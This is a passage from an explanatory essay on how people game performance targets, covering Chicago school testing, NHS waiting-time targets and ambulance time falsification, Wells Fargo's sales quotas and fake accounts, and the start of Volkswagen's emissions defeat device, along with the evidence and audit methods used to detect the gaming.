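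Chicago's pupils may still have learned more than they otherwise would have. Pupils who could add fractions in 1998, when earlier pupils could not, had learned something useful, whatever their teachers' reasons for teaching it. Scores on complex questions also rose, though by less than half as much, and some of that rise may reflect greater effort on the day of the test. Science and social studies scores went up, and scores on the state test continued to rise. Jacob suggests that pupils may therefore have gained the skills on the Iowa test without losing much elsewhere. But the state scores had been rising before the reform, so the reform can't explain all of their later growth.

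Research outside Chicago was divided when Jacob wrote. In the studies he reviews, a programme in South Carolina brought modest gains, one in Dallas brought few, and one in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, did not raise results relative to the state average. Phelps cites more favourable findings on school-leaving examinations. The economist John Bishop, for example, found that pupils in places with such examinations did better even on international tests that carried no stakes. This is the right kind of evidence, because nobody had a reason to inflate those scores. But places that adopt leaving examinations may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, and Jacob notes that studies with better controls for pupils' earlier achievement found no effect.

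Even a modest real gain might have been worth the money. Jacob estimated that Chicago's policy cost about $447 per pupil a year in full, more than half of it for extra schooling for children who repeated a grade. Smaller classes on the Tennessee model would have cost about $3,500. This comparison favours Chicago because some of its gain in Iowa scores was inflated, while teachers in the Tennessee experiment had less reason to prepare pupils for a particular test. Jacob thought that judgements of the policy should depend largely on how much one values the skills the Iowa test emphasised, and on how far pupils had fallen behind in skills that no standardised test measured.

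## Waiting-time targets in the English health service

A waiting time is much closer to its goal than a test score is to learning, which nobody can observe directly. Someone with chest pain wants an ambulance soon, and a clock can record when it arrives, so one might expect less room for gaming. In the early 2000s the government tied the jobs of managers in England's National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded public health system, to how long their patients waited. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services and some of the same targets but did not punish managers for missing them, so researchers could compare England with its neighbours.

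### Stars and sackings

From 2001 the government gave each acute hospital trust in England an annual rating of zero to three stars. A trust is an NHS organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. The government added ambulance trusts in 2002 and the remaining types in 2003, and by the middle of the decade the ratings covered about 600 organisations. Each rating summarised about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" mattered most, and the majority of these concerned waiting times. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror".

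Chief executives had the most to fear. The health secretary called the 12 hospitals that got no stars in the first year the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun*, a newspaper that sold more than three million copies a day, ran a two-page spread on the bosses of the nine acute hospitals with no stars that year. Other staff suffered too. Nurses at one hospital with no stars asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Trusts with three stars got public praise and more freedom from central control.

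Patients could not easily go elsewhere, so the ratings worked mainly through shame. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, argue that shame makes published measures effective. They cite an experiment in Wisconsin by Judith Hibbard and her colleagues, who compared hospitals whose quality scores were published, hospitals whose scores went only to their managers, and hospitals that got no report. The hospitals with published scores made significantly greater efforts to improve. Their managers correctly expected not to lose patients over a bad score, but they worried about their reputations.

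The targets also became stricter. The longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment was 18 months in 2000. The government cut it to 12 months in 2003, six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation.

### What a met target can hide

Bevan and Hood argue that managing by targets depends on two assumptions. One is that the measured part of performance can stand for the whole. Some aspects of a hospital's performance, such as how long people wait for an operation, are easy to measure well. For others, the available figures are only a reason to ask questions. A high death rate, for example, may mean bad surgeons or very sick patients. Much of the rest has no usable figures, and some of it was never on the government's list of priorities. Managing by targets assumes that what is left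 out doesn't matter much, or that it improves and worsens along with what is measured.

This assumption did not hold for the star ratings. One study found no relation between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care for adults. In the worst medical scandals of the period, children at the Bristol Royal Infirmary died after heart surgery at a very high rate in the 1990s, and the family doctor Harold Shipman murdered at least 215 of his patients. Bevan and Hood point out that the organisation concerned would not have lost a star in either case.

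The other assumption is that gaming stays at a tolerable level. This depends on who is being evaluated, and Bevan and Hood describe four kinds of people. "Saints" report their own failures, as one London hospital did when it twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work. "Honest triers", among whom Bevan and Hood include the Bristol unit, do not volunteer bad news but do not falsify the figures. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs", such as Shipman, have quite different aims and manipulate the data to hide what they do.

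The proportions of saints and gamers can change. A saint who reports honestly gets a worse rating than a gamer with the same results, and after a few years of this some saints may learn to game, so a government cannot assume that staff will go on behaving as they did before it introduced a target.

Suppose, then, that a trust reports that it has met all its targets. Bevan and Hood list four possible explanations, which the report alone cannot distinguish:

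- The trust is doing well at everything.
- It is doing well at what the targets cover and has neglected the rest.
- The figures are accurate, but staff reached them in a way that defeats the purpose.
- The trust missed its targets and hid the fact, by exploiting vague definitions or making up data.

Effort shifting, which also occurred in Chicago's schools, can cause serious harm. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that 25 patients had lost their vision over two years as a result, and that the true number was probably higher. The clinic really had shortened the wait for new patients, so an auditor comparing its figures with its appointment book would have found nothing wrong.

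### Eight minutes for an ambulance

The ambulance target seemed well founded. Services had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Research in Scotland had found that 6% of people in cardiac arrest whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching them all within eight or five minutes would have raised survival to between 8% and 10%. The government suggested that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 lives a year.

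In 2000–01, when all ambulance services were supposed to reach the target, only three of 32 did so. The worst reached 42% of the relevant calls in time. Star ratings began for ambulance services the following year, and a service that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time could expect no stars. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 services met the target and the worst managed 68%.

Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, a body set up to regulate the quality of NHS care, discovered that staff at one service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. They then examined the records of every ambulance service in England. Response times vary for many reasons, such as traffic and distance, so the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly after its peak as response times get longer. About a third of services had a sudden drop at exactly eight minutes,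 and some had a tall spike just before it. To check whether a drop was larger than chance would produce, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls that took between seven and eight minutes, extended it to nine minutes and compared the prediction with the actual count. At most of the services where they judged the drop significant, the count lay outside the range predicted from the line.

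Changing a recorded time is falsification, but an odd graph can have an innocent cause. One service had spikes at every whole minute, not only at eight minutes, because its staff entered many times by hand and rounded them to the nearest minute.

The false times also explain less of the improvement than the graphs might suggest. The inspectors estimated that corrections raised a service's result by at most 6%, whereas results had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real. They found few accounts of how services achieved it, but Essex bought new vehicles, improved its staffing and trained practitioners in emergency care.

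They are more worried about two definitions that the government had left loose. One was the definition of category A, which local services decided for themselves. The share of emergency calls they put in the category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that controllers classed a call as category A only if an ambulance could get there in time, or downgraded it afterwards if the ambulance was late. Such reclassification could improve the figures without any ambulance arriving sooner. The inspectors found hard evidence of it only once, but services classified calls so differently that two could reach the same percentage of category A calls in time while doing quite different work.

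The other was when the clock started. Officially it started once the call-taker had the details of the call, but practice varied. If one service starts timing a minute later than another, a response of 8 minutes 40 seconds becomes 7 minutes 40 seconds without anyone recording a false time. Starting late shortens every recorded time by the same amount, so it would not show up as a spike at eight minutes.

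Some services also allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where a crew could reach more people in eight minutes. Urgent requests from family doctors did not count as category A, so they could get lower priority even when the patient was very ill. Results also worsened for less urgent calls, where less was at stake. A minor target required that 95% of these calls get a response within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 in rural ones. The number of services meeting it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 two years later, and then to seven after the government dropped the target.

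The falsification continued after the inspectors exposed it. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS's fraud investigators, an audit found that six of the 31 services had not recorded response times accurately. Some started the clock late, and others changed a call's category afterwards. At the Wiltshire service, which the inspectors had earlier named among the worst offenders, control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The service had changed its leadership at least twice in the meantime.

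Bevan and Hamblin suggest auditing ambulance response times by measuring the proportion of patients with cardiac arrest whose hearts the crew restarts. This proportion should rise if ambulances really are arriving sooner. If it does not, somebody should investigate how the reported response times improved.

### Four hours in the emergency department

Hospitals had a four-hour limit on each patient's stay in the emergency department. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the three months to June 2004, although more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, also found that patients were more satisfied.

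However, patients reported longer waits than hospitals did. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had been within the limit, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said the same. Some patients may have misremembered, or counted time that the hospital did not. But they had no reason to protect a hospital's rating, so the survey is a reasonable audit measure. Two years earlier, the survey figure was 69%. Together, these results suggest that waits did become shorter, but that the official figures overstated hospitals' performance.

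Hospitals gamed the limit in several ways. Doctors told the British Medical Association, their professional body, that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period over which the government measured performance. This is a form of test detection, since the department performs at its best only while it is being measured. Other hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside, where the four-hour clock had not started, until they were confident of seeing them in time. This is reclassification of timing, and it also harmed other people, because the waiting ambulances could not answer calls. A related target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency. Some met it by moving patients' trolleys into hallways and calling the trolleys beds.

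Inspections and surveys revealed these practices but did not show how common or harmful they were. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2007) looked for harm across the whole system, using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006. They checked whether hospitals put less effort into work that the target did not cover, and whether improvements existed only on paper. Waiting times improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted. This is good evidence against widespread damage from the target, but weaker evidence about individual hospitals, because a study of 155 trusts may miss a practice that harms patients in a few of them.

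The strongest evidence that the limit did good comes from a later period, 2011 to 2013. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) examines what doctors did as patients approached four hours. It uses records of 15 million visits, linked to national data on deaths, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. By then, hospitals that missed the target paid a fine of more than twice the average income from an emergency patient, and managers still risked dismissal. Departments hired staff to watch the clock and warn doctors when a patient was near the limit.

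There was a large spike in the number of visits ending at four hours, and a visit was 2.5 times more likely to end in the ten minutes before the limit. Researchers can use the spike to estimate what the limit changed, as they can with school exam scores just above a pass mark. In outline, they draw a smooth curve through the waits well away from four hours, treat it as what would have happened without a limit, and measure how far the actual pattern departs from it. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the limit shortened the stays of affected patients by 21 minutes. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more people to hospital, and mortality fell by 14%.

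Some of those admissions look like gaming, since sending a patient to a ward ends the measured wait whether or not the patient needs a bed. Yet fewer patients died, and either the shorter waits or the extra treatment may have helped them. To find out which, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. Waits fell by quite different amounts for patients of differing severity, while the effect on admissions was about the same for all of them. When wards were crowded, the limit led to fewer extra admissions but shortened waits by as much as at other times. Mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, and it did not fall more where admissions had risen more. In their summary on the economics website VoxEU, they say that this comparison strongly suggests that shorter waits saved lives but does not prove cause and effect.

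The two spikes look alike on a graph but have different explanations. Staff at some ambulance services rewrote the times, whereas many patients in emergency departments really did leave sooner. When results cluster just inside a limit, an evaluator can tell that people are responding to the limit, but has to check what they did, and preferably what happened to the patients, before calling it gaming.

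### Two days for a family doctor

The government also wanted family doctors to see their patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that her doctor's practice would not book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Bevan and Hood use the exchange as an example of reactive gaming and report that Blair apparently did not know how to respond.

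Suppose a patient rings on Monday and asks for an appointment on Friday, when she has the day off. If the surgery books it, she will appear to have waited four days, and the surgery will have missed the target. If the receptionist tells her to ring back on Wednesday, she will appear to have waited two. She can see the same doctor on Friday either way, but ringing back means making another call and risking that all the appointments have gone.

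This is reclassification, because the surgery changes when the wait officially begins. It also shows a fault in the measure, which counts every wait of more than two days as a failure. Somebody with a sudden fever wants to see a doctor the same day, but somebody who needs a regular blood pressure check may prefer to book it a fortnight ahead. The target gives surgeries a reason to refuse that advance booking.

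The evidence that surgeries refused advance bookings is much thinner than the evidence on ambulances or emergency departments. Bevan and Hood cite a newspaper report of the exchange and do not estimate how many surgeries did this or how many patients went without care as a result.

### England and its neighbours

People who defend the targets usually compare England with the rest of the United Kingdom, where health services were similar but the stakes were lower. If high stakes caused the improvement, England should have improved more than the other countries, and according to the reported figures it did.

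| | England | Scotland | Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting list waiting over 12 months for hospital admission, March 2003 | Almost none | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Category A ambulance calls reached within eight minutes, mid-2000s | About 75% | Under 60% | Under 60% | 51% |

England and Wales had the same ambulance target and the same deadline of 2001, which makes comparing them particularly useful. When the Welsh service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and the service missed those as well. The Welsh service spent more per person than rural English services did and got worse results, so money does not explain the difference. The written rules for classing calls do not explain it either. Auditors who took a sample of 471,000 Welsh calls found that English rules would have put only 0.6% more of them in category A.

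Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared waits for planned operations in England and Scotland before and after the new regime. They measured the proportions of patients waiting more than six, nine and twelve months, and assumed that without the regime these would have changed by the same amount in both countries. If the proportion with long waits fell by ten percentage points in England and by three in Scotland, for example, the estimated effect would be a reduction of seven points. They found that the regime reduced long waits whether they used published or unpublished data, though the size of the effect differed. OHE (2016) puts the effect on waits of more than six months at about 6 or 7 percentage points.

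In *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) again used Scotland as the comparison to check whether English hospitals had shortened waits by neglecting other patients. Hospitals did not appear to have moved activity away from less closely monitored care, and the quality of care did not suffer on the available measures, which included death rates. These measures would not have detected the non-fatal harm at the eye clinic, where patients went blind.

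*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that England and Wales had similar policies, hospital organisation and resources before 2001, and that afterwards they differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. By 2002, waits had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*. Hospitals in Wales believed that failure brought extra money, which would give them a reason not to improve.

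The first of two serious objections to these comparisons is that the English figures came largely from the organisations they were used to judge, so gaming could explain part of England's lead. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In 2002 auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three, or 7%. Misreporting on that scale could inflate England's results, but it could hardly produce so large a lead over Wales or Northern Ireland. The other countries' figures had faults too, and Scotland's published statistics left out large numbers of people who were waiting.

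The regime itself also differed from those of England's neighbours in more than one way, because managers faced both public humiliation and dismissal. Bevan and Hamblin acknowledge that nobody has separated the effects of the two. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the system, because publishing a league table is much easier than sacking a chief executive.

Later events in Scotland support the defenders. Scotland went on to match England's performance, which LSE, Bevan's university, attributes to stronger accountability for meeting targets. Bevan is not a neutral observer, since he helped to develop the star ratings while on secondment at the inspectorate, but he also helped to document the gaming. He thinks sanctions can work where a target directly measures something important and is hard to manipulate, as with waiting times, but are likely to do harm where the target is only a rough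 proxy, as in policing.

### Who checked the figures

Bevan and Hood thought the government could have had the benefits of targets with less gaming. The NHS had many inspectors and auditors, but none of them systematically checked the data behind the ratings, a gap Bevan and Hood call the "audit hole". One possible reason is that ministers had promised voters shorter waits, so they had little to gain from finding out that some of the improvement was false. Similarly, Soviet officials who supervised a factory depended on the same production figures as its managers, and they often tolerated gaming or even encouraged it.

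Their proposals include an independent body to audit performance data, more in-person visits and some randomness in what inspectors check and when. Drivers who know where a speed camera is, but not whether it is working or exactly what speed will set it off, have a reason to slow down whenever they see one. The government would still publish its general method, and would release the details afterwards, but managers could no longer plan around an exact rule.

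The case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered patients, shows why this kind of secrecy may be necessary. Statisticians later worked out that routine monitoring of deaths in family doctors' practices would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. Had he known how many deaths would trigger an investigation, he would probably have stayed below that number. Bevan and Hood conclude that monitoring with a fully published threshold would miss the next such murderer while casting suspicion on many innocent doctors.

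The government abolished star ratings after 2005, but the new system relied more on trusts' self-assessments and existing data, and less on visits. Bevan and Hood expected this to make gaming harder to find.

### Waiting lists in 2025 and 2026

England still has waiting-time targets, though it now misses some of them by a wide margin. The standard for planned treatment, in place since 2012, is that at least 92% of patients on the waiting list should have waited less than 18 weeks. In January 2025 the government promised to meet it again by March 2029, and to reach 65% by March 2026. The NHS kept the four-hour limit for emergency departments but asked hospitals to meet it for only 78% of patients by March 2026, far below the level they had reported 20 years earlier.

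Much of the recent argument concerns "validation", in which hospital staff go through the waiting list, often by contacting patients, and remove those who should not be on it. Some have already been treated, some have gone to a private hospital and some have died. Removing them makes the list more accurate and can free appointments for other people. But the list shrinks by one whether a hospital treats a patient or removes her, so a fall in the total does not show that hospitals are treating more people.

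Validation can also go wrong without anyone intending to cheat. A hospital might remove a patient who still needs a new hip because she changed her number and did not answer a text message. If hospitals do this to meet a target, it is selection. An auditor could check removals by asking a random sample of the people removed whether they still need treatment, or by counting how many of them a doctor refers again within a few months. Publishing removals separately from treatments would also show how much of any fall in the list came from each.

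## Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Managers at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, judged branch staff by how many products they sold, and investors judged the managers by a summary of the same sales. Between 2002 and 2016, employees opened millions of accounts fraudulently or without customers' permission, and persuaded customers to accept others they did not need.

Most of the evidence is in three documents that differ in standing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) contains findings that the bank neither admitted nor denied. Four of the bank's own directors oversaw Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), for which a law firm interviewed 100 people and searched 35 million documents. The bank formally admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), which ended a criminal investigation.

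*One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called the directors' report only nominally independent. A firm that advises shareholders on how to vote had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw the report. Prosecutors later praised the investigation as detailed and transparent, but the report is still least reliable where it plays down the problem.

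### Products per household

Wells Fargo measured how many products, such as current accounts, debit cards and loans, the average customer household had with the bank. It called this "cross-sell" and published the figure from at least 2000 until 2016. The practice came from Norwest, a bank that merged with Wells Fargo in 1998. By the end of 2013 the figure was 6.16.

The number of products a customer held was a sensible sign of loyalty as long as customers chose the products themselves. Someone who has her salary, mortgage and credit card at one bank has a lot to move if she leaves, and she probably would not have taken the mortgage there if she had been unhappy with the account. But giving an unhappy customer a third savings account doesn't make her loyal, so pushing products to raise the number broke its link with loyalty. This is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms.

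Wells Fargo told investors that it sold customers only what they needed. Managers in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, set sales goals that rose nearly every year until 2013. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run regional banking since 2002, took charge of the whole division in 2007. Her managers called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them.

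### Nine sales a day

The annual goals became daily ones in the branches. Scorecards, updated daily, compared each employee's sales with the plan, and daily and monthly reports ranked the districts. Each January the bank raised the daily targets for a campaign called "Jump into January". In Los Angeles, district managers in costumes formed two lines, and branch managers ran between them to a whiteboard to report their sales.

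Bonuses were small. In early 2012 a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who averaged eleven could earn $500. With about 63 working days in a quarter, the extra $250 required about 126 more sales, or about $2 per sale. Many employees believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals, and this fear probably mattered more than the bonuses. The law firm read the records of 1,341 investigations that ended in a dismissal or resignation, and found that employees often blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. They had a reason to say they had acted out of fear rather than greed, but other evidence in the directors' report supports their account. The consumer bureau cited both motives.

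Earlier gaming also raised later goals, because managers calculated each year's growth from the previous year's sales, including the useless ones. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, of which customers want 800. If the target rises by 10% and demand stays the same, the branch has to sell 300 useless products the next year instead of 200. After another 10% rise, it has to sell 410. Regional managers complained about this to head office, but senior managers there thought they were trying to negotiate easier goals.

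### What employees did

The mildest form of gaming was selling people products they would not use. Employees talked customers into second and third current accounts, or opened accounts for relatives. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts, an adult daughter with 18, a husband with 21, a brother with 14 and a father with four. Arizona rose from last place to first in the regional sales rankings within two years, partly because employees there opened several accounts for the same customer on the same day. Tolstedt held up Arizona's regional head as a model for others.

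Some employees also delayed opening accounts that customers had asked for in December so that the accounts would count towards the January campaign. This is reclassification, and it did customers little harm apart from the delay.

Like some teachers in Chicago, other employees falsified records. They forged signatures, applied for credit cards in customers' names and set PINs for debit cards that nobody had requested. The PINs allowed them to open online banking profiles, which also earned sales credit.

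Some of the worst practices grew out of the bank's attempts to check quality. From 2002 it tracked how many new accounts customers put money into, and it later tied bonuses to this "funding rate". Employees responded with "simulated funding". They opened an account without the customer's permission, moved the minimum deposit into it from their real account, and earned credit for a funded sale. Employees got credit for online bill payment only after the customer had made a payment, so they encouraged customers to make a token one.

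The bank also surveyed customers about their service, which could have worked as an audit measure. But some employees replaced customers' phone numbers or email addresses so that the bank could not reach them. One branch manager and her staff deleted at least 192 phone numbers. Millions of customer accounts had false contact details or were linked to a branch's or an employee's address, though employees did not always do this to avoid the survey. The surveys that came back were favourable and reassured the chief executive, John Stumpf, that the division was well run.

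### How much of the number was false

The best-known figures come from the bank's analysis of May 2011 to July 2015, which identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. These figures are uncertain because consultants looked for suspicious patterns and did not ask each customer. The consumer bureau concluded only that employees had opened "hundreds of thousands" of unauthorised deposit accounts and applied for "tens of thousands" of cards. The analysis also covered only about four years of a practice that lasted at least 14 years.

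Most of these accounts cost the customer nothing directly. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred fees totaling about $2 million, or roughly $24 per account. About 14,000 of the cards incurred $403,145 in fees. The bank also admitted that it had damaged some customers' credit ratings and misused their personal information.

Falsification seems to have had little effect on the published number of products per household. Wells Fargo's directors had consultants recalculate it without all unfunded deposit accounts and all the suspect accounts and credit cards, and it fell by no more than 0.04 in any quarter. One reason is that the bank usually closed unfunded accounts within 60 to 90 days. A fake savings account therefore gave the employee full credit on the day of the sale but soon dropped out of the figure that investors saw.

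Unused products added far more to the measure. The bank kept unused debit cards, the largest category in the measure, open for up to four years. When executives worked on an alternative measure that counted only products in use, they found that customers had not used up to 10% of the counted products in the past year. On a measure of about six products per household, that is roughly 0.6, or 15 times the directors' figure of 0.04. Not all of this was gaming, since people sign up for things and then forget them, which one manager called the "bread-maker effect". The directors' figure also excludes unauthorised debit cards and bill payment services, so it understates falsification.

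In 2013 the measure rose by 0.11, reaching a level that the bank told investors was a record. The bank had quietly added a product, international money transfers, which contributed 0.04. The other 0.07 came from a rise in products that customers had not used for at least a year. Executives considered publishing the alternative measure but never did, partly because they feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

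### Reading the warnings

The bank had good evidence of gaming early on. In 2002 it found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had been gaming a sales campaign. Two years later an internal investigator reported that cases of gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. He wrote that employees felt they could not meet their goals honestly and feared for their jobs. He recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals, as two similar banks had done with good results. The report went to the chief auditor and several others, but there is no evidence they passed it further up.

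Managers dismissed employees instead. By 2013 the division was firing about 1,000 people a year, or 1% of its workforce, for sales misconduct. When Stumpf asked for the figure, he and Tolstedt took it as good news, because it seemed to show that 99% were behaving properly. But the figure included only the people the bank had caught, and a different 1% were fired each year.

The figure is even less reassuring because at least 30% of the division's staff left in every 12-month period from 2011 to 2015. Some of them may have been unwilling to cheat and unable to meet the goals without cheating. If so, the targets changed who worked at the bank as well as how employees behaved.

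Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300. Almost all of them worked in branches. From 2011 to 2015 only nine people above the level of branch manager lost their jobs or resigned over such an investigation.

Outside pressure forced the bank to address the problem. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on its sales culture in late 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015. That month, a presentation to a board committee mentioned 230 dismissals, although the committee had asked for the total number. The directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals in September 2016, when the bank settled with the city and two federal regulators.

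### After the quotas

Wells Fargo ended product sales goals in its branches on 1 October 2016. It raised the share of fixed pay, based bonuses on customer service and began emailing customers whenever someone opened an account in their name. It also planned 15,000 to 20,000 site visits a year, some by "mystery shoppers" posing as customers.

Conditions had begun to improve before then, as the bank lowered its goals from 2013 and tightened its checks.

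| | Mid-2000s | Worst point | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts that customers funded | About 90% (2005) | Under 80% (2012) | Over 95% |
| Allegations of sales misconduct per quarter | 288 (2007) | 1,469 (late 2013) | 958 |
| Resulting dismissals and resignations per quarter | 61 (2007) | 447 (late 2013) | 162 |

None of these figures reliably shows the effect of the goals. Simulated funding raised the funding rate, and the number of allegations depends on how hard people look for misconduct. The bank paused its active monitoring in late 2013 and early 2014. But suspected cases of simulated funding also fell steadily after the third quarter of 2013. Products per household stopped growing in 2014. Prosecutors attribute this largely to slower sales, which they say were partly due to the tighter controls. This is what we would expect if gaming had produced much of the earlier growth.

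The bank paid $185 million in the 2016 settlements, including $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the criminal investigation and two civil cases, and $500 million of that was for investors, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the bank if it kept to the terms for three years.

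Regulators took longer to relax their controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, ended its 2016 order more than seven years later, Dodd Frank Update reported. The Federal Reserve limited the bank's total assets in 2018 and kept that limit until June 2025.

The board took back or cancelled more than $180 million in senior executives' pay, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt. In 2020 Stumpf accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine. In 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Her crime was misleading the regulator about the gaming, not setting the goals that led to it. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement.

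### Do quotas work?

In 2012 Matthew Raphaelson, who set the division's sales goals, told the bank's chief risk officer that he kept in mind the investor Charlie Munger's remark that low goals reduce performance and high goals increase cheating. There is good evidence that stronger incentives can both improve performance and increase cheating.

Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) studies Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In the mid-1990s Safelite switched from paying its fitters by the hour to paying them for each windscreen they installed, with a guaranteed minimum. Output per worker rose by 44%, and profits rose too. About half of the increase in output came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest came from the new pay attracting and keeping faster fitters.

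The number of windscreens installed was close to what Safelite wanted, and customers needed every one of them. A fitter whose windscreen failed also had to replace it without pay, whereas a Wells Fargo banker who sold a useless debit card usually faced no consequences. In 2012, one of Tolstedt's senior staff suggested that the bank stop paying bonuses for cards that customers never used and accounts that they never funded. Employees could have got around such a rule, as simulated funding shows, but it would at least have removed the reward for the easiest kind of gaming.

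*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) estimates the cost of gaming by salespeople at a large software company. The more a salesperson sold in a quarter, the higher the commission rate on further sales. Suppose the rate is 5% at the start of a quarter and 20% after $1 million in sales. A saleswoman who has passed $1 million has a customer willing to pay $500,000 next quarter, when the deal would earn her $25,000. If she offers a $100,000 discount to get the customer to sign now, she earns 20% of $400,000, or $80,000. The company loses $100,000 in revenue and pays her $55,000 more.

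Larkin found that salespeople timed their deals to increase their commissions, and that they agreed to much lower prices in the quarters when closing a deal earned them the most. He estimated that this mispricing cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue. The estimate does not show whether the scheme was worth having, because under a flat commission the salespeople might have sold less or the best of them might have left.

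Lazear's fitters and Larkin's salespeople were pursuing their own interests. Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for a different problem, in which managers come to treat the measure as if it were the goal. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler tested this in experiments where participants played managers carrying out a company's strategy. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy than when it depended on several. In a second paper (2013), participants who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to it. These were short exercises with modest rewards, so they show that surrogation can happen but not how common it is in companies.

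Tayler later used Wells Fargo as an example of surrogation, and some of the evidence fits. Stumpf, for instance, wrote that the bank fought "like cats and dogs" for its cross-sell numbers. But the example does not fit Tolstedt well, because she had explained the danger herself. In a 2004 email to Stumpf, she warned that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble", and that looking at only one measure would produce unfunded accounts that added nothing to revenue or customer loyalty. In 2012, when colleagues asked why Tolstedt was drawing up a plan they knew was unattainable, the head of deposit products replied that the cross-sell measure had her "backed up against the wall".

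## Volkswagen's emissions tests

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. On ordinary roads, two of these cars emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, air pollutants that harm people's health. The managers and engineers who built this gaming into the cars were a much smaller group than the thousands of Wells Fargo employees who gamed a sales figure one account at a time.

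The laboratory readings were accurate because the cars ran cleanly during the test, so a regulator could have checked every instrument and found nothing wrong. This method, test detection, worked for years because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would be.

### A test that anyone could look up

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it submits results from the agency's published tests. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, issues its own certificates under rules that are at least as strict.

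In the laboratory, the car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while it stays in place. The car follows a prescribed pattern of speeds, called a cycle, while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American cycle imitates a city journey with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles an hour, according to *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017).

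Regulators fixed and published the test cycle so that they could compare cars fairly and independent laboratories could repeat the test. But a car that follows the cycle has covered a predictable distance at every moment, and a driver in real traffic would hardly ever match those distances for long. Volkswagen's software checked the time and distance travelled, among other conditions. If these conditions fitted a test, the car ran in a mode that met the emissions limit. Otherwise it switched to a mode with much weaker emission controls.

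Under American law, this is a defeat device, which means any device that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions for purposes such as starting the engine and preventing accidents.

### What dirtier exhaust paid for

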